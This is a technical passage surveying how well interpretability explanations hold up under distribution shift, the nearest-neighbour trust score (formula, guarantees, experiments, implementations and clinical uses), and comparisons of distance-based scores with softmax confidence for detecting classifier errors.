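The same check shows that no sentence in the set of familiar structures had more than 30 symbols, so the near-100% agreement there shows only that four dimensions are enough for short sentences. The set of new structures with up to 32 symbols was meant to remove this difference in length, but it probably didn't do so completely, because structures that recur by chance tend to be the shortest. The bracket experiment therefore partly compares easy and hard cases, and deeper nesting is its clearest test of out-of-distribution inputs.

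Difficult inputs could also lower agreement on their own. When the original model scores two answers almost equally, almost any disturbance can change its prediction. Comparing the proxy with a random disturbance of the same size would show how much of the gap is specific to the discarded directions. *Position* (2026) similarly calls for random baselines, citing evidence that common measures of fidelity can mislead on out-of-distribution inputs.

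The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and simplifying several heads at once might have produced larger gaps. In a further test, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. There was no discernible gap when the new instructions combined a familiar verb in unfamiliar ways, and a small but consistent gap when they required longer sequences than those in the training data.

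### Refitting on new data

More recent work on larger language models supports the concern that a simplification may be less accurate on text unlike the data used to fit it. Language models store the keys and values of earlier text as they generate more, and engineers compress this store by keeping only a few directions. *OjaKV* (2025) reports that directions fitted to Wikipedia text had a relative error of 0.035 on that text and 0.255 on a news-summarisation task. Some of this increase may be ordinary overfitting, since the lower error was measured on the text used for fitting.

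A larger error does not always make the model fail. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) calibrated a compression method on computer code, then tested it on natural language. The model could still retrieve information from its context, and at 16-fold compression the method matched or beat two rival methods in most cases. The code files contained comments in ordinary language, which may have helped.

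In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. Both can become less faithful to the model on new inputs, because these inputs rotate the directions along which the model's activations are largest.

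For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and their average square on new inputs is 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. Keeping only the first direction retains 90% of the total. Keeping only a direction fitted to familiar data that lies 30 degrees from the first retains 9 × ¾ + 1 × ¼ = 7, or 70%.

Lim and colleagues tried to correct the rotation in a GPT-2 transcoder, using prompts designed to induce false statements. They first rotated the transcoder's directions to match those of the new activations, then refitted the directions to reconstruct these activations more closely. To measure fidelity, they removed the 32 highest-ranked features and recorded how much the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger fall means the transcoder had found features the model relied on.

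| Change to the transcoder | Misalignment with new activations | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Perfect alignment alone made the explanation worse. Training on data from the right distribution did not guarantee an improvement either, since a transcoder trained from scratch on new data scored only 0.53. PCA fitted to the new prompts scored 0.91, but its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than the unmodified transcoder's did. The researchers also adapted a sparse autoencoder for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the full correction raised the fidelity score only from 0.789 to 0.794. Refitting is therefore useful, but the result still needs to be tested.

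### Explanations that did carry over

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data it was based on from how well it predicts new observations. Several recent studies have tested the second property, and their results limit how widely the warning from the bracket experiments applies.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal features to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate features that carried intermediate results. They then copied these features from a new prompt into prompts the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as expected.

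On familiar prompts, the method based on tested features predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. When the researchers changed the currency format, the feature-based method's AUC fell only to 0.856, while the classifier's fell to 0.627. The feature-based method was the best predictor for eight of ten such changes across five tasks. Features chosen for their effect on the output seem to transfer better than features chosen only because they correlate with success. The study did not compare these methods with leading principal components.

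A circuit for grammatical agreement also transferred well. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), changing the circuit's activations moved the model's preference between verb forms 83% of the way to the expected value, compared with 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. The circuit failed in one variation, which added an adverb after a distracting noun.

However, intervening on a component with familiar data can be a poor guide to what it does on other data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid sentences in a language with one type of bracket. The models could fit the training data either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The sentence `)(` distinguishes the two rules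 because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar sentences usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, so attention patterns on familiar data could predict behaviour on new data. But when Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar sentences fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar sentences often changed substantially. The two changes were only weakly correlated (0.24). For one kind of head that tracked nesting, the intervention improved performance on unfamiliar sentences, so these heads were a sign of which rule the network had learned but interfered with its use.

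Predictions of failure may be more reliable than predictions of success. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified the circuit, or set of internal units, that 13 language models used most for sums written in digits. Median accuracy was 87.4% on these sums but 36.4% on the same sums in English words. A model that hardly used its digit circuit on a sum in words almost always got it wrong, while using the circuit made a correct answer more likely but still far from certain.

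## The trust score: comparing a classifier with its nearest neighbours

De Varda and colleagues used a language model's internal units to predict whether it would get a sum right. The trust score also predicts whether an answer is reliable, but it needs only the answer and a set of labelled examples. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an alternative to the classifier's own reported confidence. The score compares an input's distance from known examples of the predicted class with its distance from known examples of every other class. If the input lies much closer to another class, the prediction is doubtful.

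### Computing the score

The method first removes the most isolated examples in each class, because a single mislabelled or atypical example could distort the distances. For an example x, rₖ(x) is the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains k examples of its class, counting x itself. A large radius means x lies in a sparse region. The analyst chooses a fraction α, and the algorithm drops that fraction of each class, starting with the largest radii.

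For a new input x, let p be the class the classifier predicts and q the nearest other class. If Hₚ and H_q are the examples of these classes that remain after filtering, the trust score is

ξ = d(x, H_q) / d(x, Hₚ),

where d is the distance from x to the closest example in the set. At a score of 1, the input is equally far from both classes. Above 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier working from the same filtered examples would make the same prediction, and below 1 it would make a different one. The score has no upper limit.

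Suppose class A has examples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0 on a line, and class B has examples at 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7. The classifier predicts B for an input at 2.9. The nearest A example is at distance 0.1 and the nearest B example at distance 0.2, so without filtering the score is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which suggests that the prediction is wrong.

We now set k = 2 and α = 0.2. The count includes the point itself, so each radius is the distance to the nearest other example of the class.

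| Example in class A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

A fifth of class A's five examples is one, so the algorithm removes the stray example at 3.0. A fifth of class B's four examples is less than one, so it removes none of them. The nearest remaining A example is at 0.6, so the score rises to 2.3/0.2 = 11.5.

Dropping the example at 3.0 is right if it was a mislabelled B. But it could also be a patient with a rare form of disease A. The next patient with that form may well lie near 2.9, and the wrong diagnosis B would then get a very high score. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases. With k = 10, the value Jiang and colleagues used, every member of an isolated group of fewer than ten has a large radius, because the tenth example has to come from outside the group. These members are therefore among the first examples the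 algorithm drops.

### What a user learns from it

A trust score helps a user decide whether to rely on a prediction. For instance, a hospital could send every case with a score below some threshold to a doctor. The hospital would have to choose the threshold itself, by checking the scores of labelled cases it had set aside.

The trust score does not explain why the model made the prediction. When the analyst measures distances between raw inputs, the model affects the score only through the class it predicts. Two loan classifiers, one relying on income and the other on postcode, get identical scores for every applicant for whom they predict the same class.

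A ratio also does not show how far away the examples are. In the filtered example, an input at 1.85 lies halfway between the two classes and has a score of 1. An input at 100 is unlike anything in the data, but its score for class B is 99.4/96.3, or about 1.03. Jiang and colleagues suggest using trust scores to detect when new data have drifted from the training data. An analyst doing this should look at the distances as well as their ratio.

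### The theorem

Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee that compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier h\*, which always answers with the most probable class for the given input. No classifier that sees the same features can do better on average. Let M_i be the true dense region of class i, which the filtered examples estimate. The theorem assumes that for any two classes i and j,

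if d(x, M_i) / d(x, M_j) < 1 − γ, then P(y = i | x) > P(y = j | x).

In words, if an input is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by a sufficient margin, the closer class must also be the more probable one. The number γ sets the size of the margin. Under this and some regularity assumptions, the following holds with high probability for every input and every classifier h, provided there are enough examples:

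ξ < 1 − γ − e₁ implies h(x) ≠ h\*(x),

1/ξ < 1 − γ − e₂ implies h(x) = h\*(x).

The corrections e₁ and e₂ allow for errors in the estimated regions. If no estimated distance is off by more than ε, then

e₁ = ε / (d(x, Mₚ) + ε) · (d(x, M_q) / d(x, Mₚ) + 1),

and e₂ is the same expression with p and q exchanged.

Once the error ε is bounded, the proof is short. The score can't be lower than (d(x, M_q) − ε) / (d(x, Mₚ) + ε), which equals the true ratio of distances minus e₁. A score below the first threshold therefore means the true ratio is below 1 − γ. By the margin assumption, q is then more probable than p, so the classifier didn't choose the most probable class. Similarly, a high score means the predicted class is closer than the nearest other class by the required margin. It is then closer than every other class by that margin, so it is the most probable.

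With γ = 0.2 and negligible errors, a score below 0.8 implies that the classifier disagrees with the best classifier, and a score above 1.25 implies that it agrees. The theorem implies neither for scores between these values. The two scores in the worked example, 0.5 and 11.5, lead to opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

A classifier can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of patients with certain measurements have disease A and 40% have disease B, the best classifier predicts A and is wrong for four patients in ten. A high trust score does not reveal this risk of error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that the score can show when a classifier is making an unreasonable decision.

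The margin assumption can also fail, especially when one class is much more common than another. Suppose a blood measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in healthy people and mean 3 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and 99% of people are healthy. Someone with a value of 2.5 is about five times as likely to be healthy as sick. But with α = 0.1, the dense region runs from about −1.6 to 1.6 for healthy people and from about 1.4 to 4.6 for sick people. The value 2.5 is inside the sick region and outside the healthy one, so "healthy", the best possible answer, gets a score close to zero. This happens because the algorithm filters each class separately and ignores how common the classes are. Many medical and financial datasets are unbalanced in this way.

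### Intrinsic dimension

The number of examples needed depends mainly on the dimension of the data. The bound on ε contains the term n^(−1/2D), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. Halving this term takes 2^(2D) times as many examples, which is 16 times for two features and about a million times for ten, so the bound would be useless for a picture with hundreds of pixels.

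Real data often have fewer degrees of freedom than features. If someone photographs the same digit at many angles, each picture may have 784 pixels, but only the angle changes, so the pictures lie along a curve in 784-dimensional space and their intrinsic dimension is 1. Jiang and colleagues show that the intrinsic dimension d can replace D in the bound, without changing the algorithm or giving it the value of d.

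This result still holds if a fraction η of the examples is noise scattered through the whole space, as long as α is larger than η so that the filter can remove the noise. The other examples must lie exactly on the lower-dimensional surface, although Jiang and colleagues describe the data as lying near it. Small measurement errors in every feature of every example would break this assumption.

In practice, a user can't check most of these conditions. The data determine γ and the number of examples required, but nobody knows either value for a real dataset. The theorem also requires α to be greater than zero, so it doesn't apply to the unfiltered score, which many people use.

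### The original experiments

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers have long used to compare algorithms. They trained a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a logistic regression on each dataset. They fixed k at 10 and chose α by cross-validation.

They ranked the test predictions by trust score and measured how many of those above each percentile were correct. They then reversed the ranking and measured how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong. They did the same with the classifier's own confidence and with a nearest-neighbour ratio that ignores the classifier's prediction. When they averaged the results over repeated random splits of the data, the trust score was consistently the best of the three at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions.

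The researchers stopped a neural network at different points in its training on a dataset of handwritten digits. The trust score did better than the network's confidence at every point, but its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

It helped little or not at all with image networks.

| Dataset | Classes | Network's accuracy | Gain over confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.07% | little or none |
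| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 95.45% | little or none |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 93.56% | little or none |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 70.48% | essentially a negative result |

For these datasets, the researchers measured distances between the networks' activations, which they first reduced to 20 dimensions with PCA to save time. They also skipped the filtering step. The score did about as well on the reduced activations as on the full layers, so PCA is probably not the main cause of the poor results.

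High accuracy can't be the whole explanation either, because the CIFAR-100 network made by far the most mistakes and should have left the most room for improvement. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and its network has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten. Either difference could make the nearest examples less informative. Later researchers have compared the two kinds of score on deep image classifiers in more detail.

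### Curved boundaries and a later test on tables

A trust score depends only on the examples closest to the input, so the boundary between classes can have any shape. In the XOR problem, with the four corners (±1, ±1) as the labelled examples, an input at (0.9, 0.8) is 0.22 from the nearest "same" corner and 1.80 from the nearest "different" one. The prediction "same" therefore scores 8.1, and "different" scores 0.12.

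The score should therefore be most useful for classifiers whose boundaries are too simple for the data. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) partly supports this. It reports tests of several ways of detecting errors on tabular datasets, including ones of printed letters, satellite measurements and credit card defaults. The table gives AUC in per cent, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

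| Classifier | Dataset | Own confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LetterRecognition | 85.3 | 95.8 |
| Logistic regression | Landsat | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| Logistic regression | CardDefault | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| Random forest | LetterRecognition | 93.9 | 91.0 |
| Random forest | Landsat | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Random forest | CardDefault | 68.9 | 59.7 |
| Neural network | LetterRecognition | 90.7 | 88.5 |
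| Neural network | Landsat | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Neural network | CardDefault | 69.0 | 60.2 |

The trust score performed best in three of the nine cases. The largest gain was for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression draws a flat boundary between each pair of classes, so it makes systematic errors wherever the true boundary bends. Nearby examples can reveal these errors. Random forests and neural networks can fit boundaries that bend, and the score added less for them.

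These results are less favourable than those of 2018, when the trust score also beat the confidence of random forests. The two studies used different measures of success, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a user can't assume that the trust score will beat the model's confidence on tabular data.

Jiang and colleagues left out methods for calibrating confidence because these usually keep the order of the predictions, at least with two classes. With more classes, the order can change. On the letters, temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, raised the AUC of the neural network's confidence from 90.7 to 93.8, well above the trust score.

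On the credit card data, the trust score did worse than the classifier's confidence for all three classifiers. Xiong and colleagues argue that a classifier's output matters more when nearby examples often have different labels. Their method, NeighborAgg, combines information from several neighbours in each class with the classifier's probabilities, and learns how much weight to give each from labelled validation data. It did better than both the trust score and the classifier's confidence in all nine cases. The neighbours and the classifier's confidence therefore seem to contain partly different information, even where the trust score alone does badly.

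### Distances depend on the features

The trust score has no built-in way of determining which features matter. Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient with a temperature of 39.0 °C and a height of 1.70 m has an infection. The nearest infected example has a temperature of 39.2 °C and a height of 1.80 m, and the nearest healthy example has a temperature of 37.0 °C and a height of 1.71 m. With height in metres, the patient's distances from these examples are 0.22 and 2.0, and the score is 8.9. With height in centimetres, the distances are 10.0 and 2.2, and the score falls to 0.22. The classifier can make the same prediction in both cases if its weights match the units.

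Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for a version of the method in the Python library Alibi, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features differ greatly in scale. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of the units but gives an irrelevant feature as much weight as an important one. Suppose the relevant features put an input at a squared distance of 1 from the predicted class and 9 from the other, so the score is √(9/1), or 3. Fifty irrelevant features would add roughly 2 each to both squared distances, and the score would drop to √(109/101), or about 1.04. This is one reason the method works best with few features. For images, Seldon recommends first reducing the dimensions with PCA or an autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it).

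Another option is to use the trained model to measure how close examples are. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) does this for random forests, counting two cases as close if they often end up in the same leaf of the forest's trees. Trees split the data at thresholds on single features, so closeness doesn't depend on a feature's units or on features that no tree splits on.

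Rhodes and colleagues propose two scores based on these proximities. One resembles the score of 2018, because it divides the highest proximities to examples of one class by the highest proximities to examples of all other classes. The other uses the forest's own record of mistakes. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data, so for any training example there are trees that never saw it, and their votes show whether the forest would have classified it correctly. The score for a new case i is

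Tᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the proximity of training example j, and cⱼ is 1 if the forest classified that example correctly and 0 otherwise. The proximities add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 means that the forest was right on 90% of similar examples, weighted by how similar they are. This is easier to interpret than a ratio of distances.

Rhodes and colleagues tested both scores on 72 datasets by removing the least trusted predictions step by step and measuring the accuracy of the rest. The area under the accuracy curve averaged 0.965 for the ratio, 0.932 for the weighted record and 0.929 for the gap between the forest's two highest class probabilities. An older ratio of proximities reached 0.964, so the new ratio barely improves on it. The comparison didn't include Jiang and colleagues' score, and it can't show how much the choice of distance contributed.

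### Checking a model in its own activations

Jiang and colleagues point out that the distances can be computed from any representation of the data, including a network's activations. Using activations often makes sense for images, because two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel and still produce similar activations. They report at one point that later layers generally worked better, though the choice of layer made little difference in their image experiments.

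A trust score computed from the model's own activations shares the model's errors. Suppose a network has learned to recognise horses by a source tag, and one of its layers records little except whether the tag is present. A picture of a sports car with the tag pasted on then lies next to the horse pictures in that layer, and the wrong answer "horse" gets a high trust score. The car would probably lie near other cars in the activations of a different network trained on pictures without tags.

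The labels can reveal some of a model's mistakes. In the XOR problem, the model g(x) = x₁ uses only whether a corner is on the right or the left. Measured by x₁ alone, every input is as close to a "same" corner as to a "different" one, so all the model's predictions get a score of 1, which is a warning. The score gives this warning because the labelled examples contradict the model's rule. It would not do so for a shortcut that works on nearly all the training examples, because the labels would not contradict the shortcut in this way.

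Filtering can remove the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric Squares dataset, each class had only 8 training images in which the background's brightness did not match the square's. If a network's activations mainly reflect the background, those 8 images lie among images of the other class, far from the rest of their own. With k = 10 their radii would be very large, and a filter with α of 2% or more would drop them first. An analyst who suspects a shortcut should therefore compute the score both with and without the filter, and look at the examples the filter removed.

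### Software

Programs that compute "the trust score" don't all use the published formula. The code that Google (2018) released measures the distance to the second-nearest example of each class instead of the nearest, and it does no filtering unless the user requests it. Its results for the worked example differ from those of the published formula.

| Version | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score for B |
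|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula, no filter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published formula, filtered | 2.3 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Google's code, no filter | 2.3 | 0.4 | 5.75 |
| Google's code, filtered | 2.5 | 0.4 | 6.25 |

Because the score uses the second-nearest example, a single stray point has little effect even without the filter, but a single genuine example of a rare subgroup has little effect too. The choice isn't explained in the code. One practical benefit is that users can score the training examples, which would otherwise all be at distance zero from their own class.

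Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists Google's repository as archived, with its last change in March 2023. Alibi's version extends the code with the option to use the distance to any chosen neighbour or an average over several, and with a second filter that removes examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels. Seldon's *alibi.confidence.trustscore module* shows that filtering is off by default here too. A newer implementation, scio's *Trust*, works on a network's internal representations and includes outlier removal as part of the method.

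Seldon suggests using the score as a warning. When it is low and conflicts with the model's probabilities, the user can run a separate explanation method on that prediction. The software also returns the closest class that the model did not predict, as an alternative for a reviewer to consider.

### Clinical uses

Medical papers use the name "trust score" for several different quantities, so a reader has to check the formula. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a study of intensive-care patients, the trust score is a weighted sum of three terms, one of which is the model's confidence, with a default weight of 0.60. This score uses no nearest neighbours, and because it includes confidence, it can't serve as an independent check on confidence. *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis*, a study of an eye disease, builds its trust score from attribution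 maps and counts a model as more trustworthy when the relevance is concentrated around the lesion. In that study, the models with the best predictive performance got the worst trust scores.

*Few-Shot Conditional Learning* uses Jiang and colleagues' ratio in a tool that classifies devices for medical test equipment. The tool uses this trust score to warn the user when a classification may be unreliable. It measures distances in the last dense layer of its own network, so the check may miss errors that arise in earlier layers.

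*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) applies trust scores to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers rather than one and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the true answers in a separate labelled sample, and finds the level of misfit that 90% of those cases stay below. For a new case, it includes every answer whose misfit is below that level.

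The guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of patients are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard, a method could meet a 90% guarantee by always including the true diagnosis for the easy patients and never for the hard ones. Kaur and colleagues found that standard prediction sets most often missed the true answer when the model was confident and wrong. They therefore let the cut-off depend on both the model's confidence and the trust score, so that a case with high confidence but low trust can get a larger set.

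They tested the method on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, with labels for six skin types from light to dark. The collection has far fewer pictures of dark skin than of light skin. The coverage gap in the table is how far coverage is from 90%, in percentage points, averaged across skin types.

| Method | Average set size | Coverage gap | Coverage for worst skin type |
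|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.3 | 1.88 | 86% |
| Separate cut-off for each skin type | 27.5 | 1.76 | 86% |
| Cut-off based on confidence and trust score | 30.2 | 1.73 | 87% |

The method with trust scores did at least as well as the one that knew each patient's skin type, which is useful because hospitals often don't record skin type. But the improvement over the standard method is about the size of the standard errors (0.13 and 0.14 for the two coverage gaps), and the sets contain three more conditions on average. A list of 30 possible conditions would be little use to a doctor in any case. Kaur and colleagues note that their method may not help where the trust score is a poor guide to how far down the model ranks the true answer.

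## Do distance scores beat a neural network's own confidence?

A neural classifier computes its softmax confidence with every prediction, so using it needs no extra computation. A trust score requires storing labelled examples and searching them for each new input. This extra work is worthwhile only if the distances can be used to find mistakes that can't be found from the confidence. In 2018, Jiang and colleagues found little sign of this on images, and other researchers have since repeated the comparison with larger networks and harder data.

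### Ranking predictions and rejecting the least trusted

A user ranks the predictions from most to least trusted, accepts those above a threshold, and passes the rest to a person or a slower model. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Error AUROC, the same AUC measure as in the tests on tabular data, doesn't depend on a threshold. It measures how often a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one across the whole ranking, where 0.5 is chance.

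Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, three of them wrong, and two scores rank them differently.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Score B | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

The 7 right and 3 wrong predictions form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Each score is higher for the right prediction in 17 of these pairs, so both have an error AUROC of 17/21, or 0.81. But at 50% coverage, the selective risk is 20% with score A and zero with score B. At 80% coverage, it is 12.5% with A and 25% with B.

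Researchers therefore often also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.141 for A and 0.122 for B. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.065, because accepting every prediction includes the three errors. Subtracting this minimum gives the excess area, about 0.08 for A and 0.06 for B. The subtraction makes classifiers of different accuracy easier to compare. Errors near the top of the ranking raise the average most, because they count at almost every level of coverage.

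### Tests that include the trust score

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, compared the trust score with softmax confidence and their own method, ConfidNet. Because softmax confidence can be high for wrong answers, they argued that the probability the network gives to the true class would be a better guide. If this probability is above ½, the network's answer is right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer is wrong. The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet, a second network, learns to predict this probability from the classifier's activations.

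The table gives error AUROC. The researchers used the same kinds of network as in 2018 for the digits and small photographs, and added a simpler one for MNIST.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
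| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| CamVid road scenes, pixel by pixel | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.850 |

The trust score beat softmax confidence only for the simplest network. Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. The road scenes are an unfair test of the trust score, because every training pixel is a possible neighbour and the researchers had to discard most of them to make the search feasible.

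In a much larger comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found that plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used the same measure of excess area to test 20 methods, including the trust score, on five networks trained on ImageNet. The test images were altered or unusual ones, on which errors are common. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as drawings. Together they provide 77 test sets, or 385 combinations of network and test set.

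| Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, trust score | Excess area, confidence | Excess area, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.839 | 0.784 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| Swin-B | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.074 | 0.067 |

(The averages for ResNet-50 and Swin-B combine the paper's separate results for each kind of image.)

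The trust score matched or beat softmax confidence on only 17 of the 385 test sets by error AUROC, but on 130 by excess area. On those additional sets, it ranked predictions less well overall but put fewer errors among the predictions it ranked highest, as score B did. Swin-B shows this most clearly, and on its images with weather effects, such as snow and fog, the trust score was ahead on both measures. The trust score's worst result was an error AUROC of 0.420, on ImageNet-A with ResNet-50, where confidence scored 0.554 and a random ranking would score about 0.5.

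### Why distances add so little

Another signal could add information to softmax confidence. ViT-B/16 has 768 activations in its last layer before the output. For any given image, a very small change in these activations affects the confidence only if the change is at least partly along one particular direction. The other 767 directions could contain evidence of mistakes that the confidence doesn't reflect.

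Shin and Kim nevertheless found that a network's confidence already contains most of the information that distances provide. When they used distance alone, comparing an image with examples of its predicted class beat comparing it with all training images by 5.6 percentage points of error AUROC. When they combined each distance with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Training pushes the classes apart in the network's activations, and the output layer uses this separation to make its prediction, so an image that lies well inside its predicted class usually gets a high confidence too.

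Their own method, CANARY, tries to isolate the rest. It runs PCA on the activations of correctly classified training images and removes the first 512 components, which should contain most of the separation between classes. It then measures the distance from what remains of a new image to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_d and s_c, by comparison with correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

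S = w ln s_c + (1 − w) ln s_d.

The researchers chose w to maximise error AUROC on ordinary images. Across the five networks, w ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always had most of the weight. The combination raised average error AUROC by 0.001 to 0.009. It was at least as good as confidence alone on 379 of the 385 test sets, and on the other six it was worse by at most 0.0002. On ImageNet-R with Swin-B, error AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

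The PCA step seems to matter less than Shin and Kim's explanation implies. When they varied how many components they removed, including none, the combined score's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. Removing components reduces storage, but much of the benefit may come simply from giving a distance a small, carefully chosen weight.

### A combination that did worse than confidence

Adding a distance can also do harm. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and tested a simpler distance, from an image's activations to the average for its predicted class. Unlike the trust score, this distance ignores the other classes. Gogulapati also tested entropy, which measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread, and a logistic regression that combined confidence, entropy and distance.

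The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for both confidence and entropy, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for all three combined. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and the table shows how many each score missed.

| Coverage | Entropy | Distance | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 281 | 461 | 286 |

The combination did almost as well as entropy at 90% coverage but accepted four times as many errors as entropy did at 50%. Gogulapati suggests that most images have a confidence close to 1, where tiny differences still help to rank them, and that noise in the distance disrupts this ranking. The experiment did not test this explanation.

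The regression could have given distance a weight of zero, so the loss also reflects how Gogulapati combined the signals. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an error rather than optimizing the ranking of predictions, and this one was fitted on only 76 errors. Shin and Kim chose their weight based on ranking quality, which may be why their combination avoided such losses.

The study also measured how many predictions a user could accept while keeping the selective risk below 5%. Gogulapati set each threshold using 1,000 separate labelled images and required a statistical upper bound on the risk to be below 5%. For example, one entropy threshold accepted 846 of these images, of which 15 were wrong, an observed risk of 1.8%. The upper bound was 4.0%, so the threshold qualified. On the test images, it accepted 84.8% of predictions, and 2.1% of those were wrong. The combination accepted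 80.6% and distance alone 62.0%. With only 250 labelled images for setting thresholds, entropy still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold for distance or the combination met the target.

These results come from one training run on one dataset, with no altered or unfamiliar images. Resampling the test images gave a range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the combination's loss in AUROC compared with confidence and entropy alone, but a second training run could give a different figure.

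### Distances between softmax outputs

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, report more encouraging results for distances to class averages. They measured distances between lists of softmax probabilities instead of activations. For each class, they averaged the probabilities over all correct predictions, then rejected any new prediction too far from the average for its class. On the MNIST training images, tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio of right to wrong predictions from 64:1 to 632:1, but it also meant rejecting about 8% of the images.

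This distance is largely softmax confidence in another form. The class averages lay close to the points where one class has probability 1 and the others 0. If the winning class has probability p, the distance from such a point is

√((1 − p)² + Σ pⱼ²),

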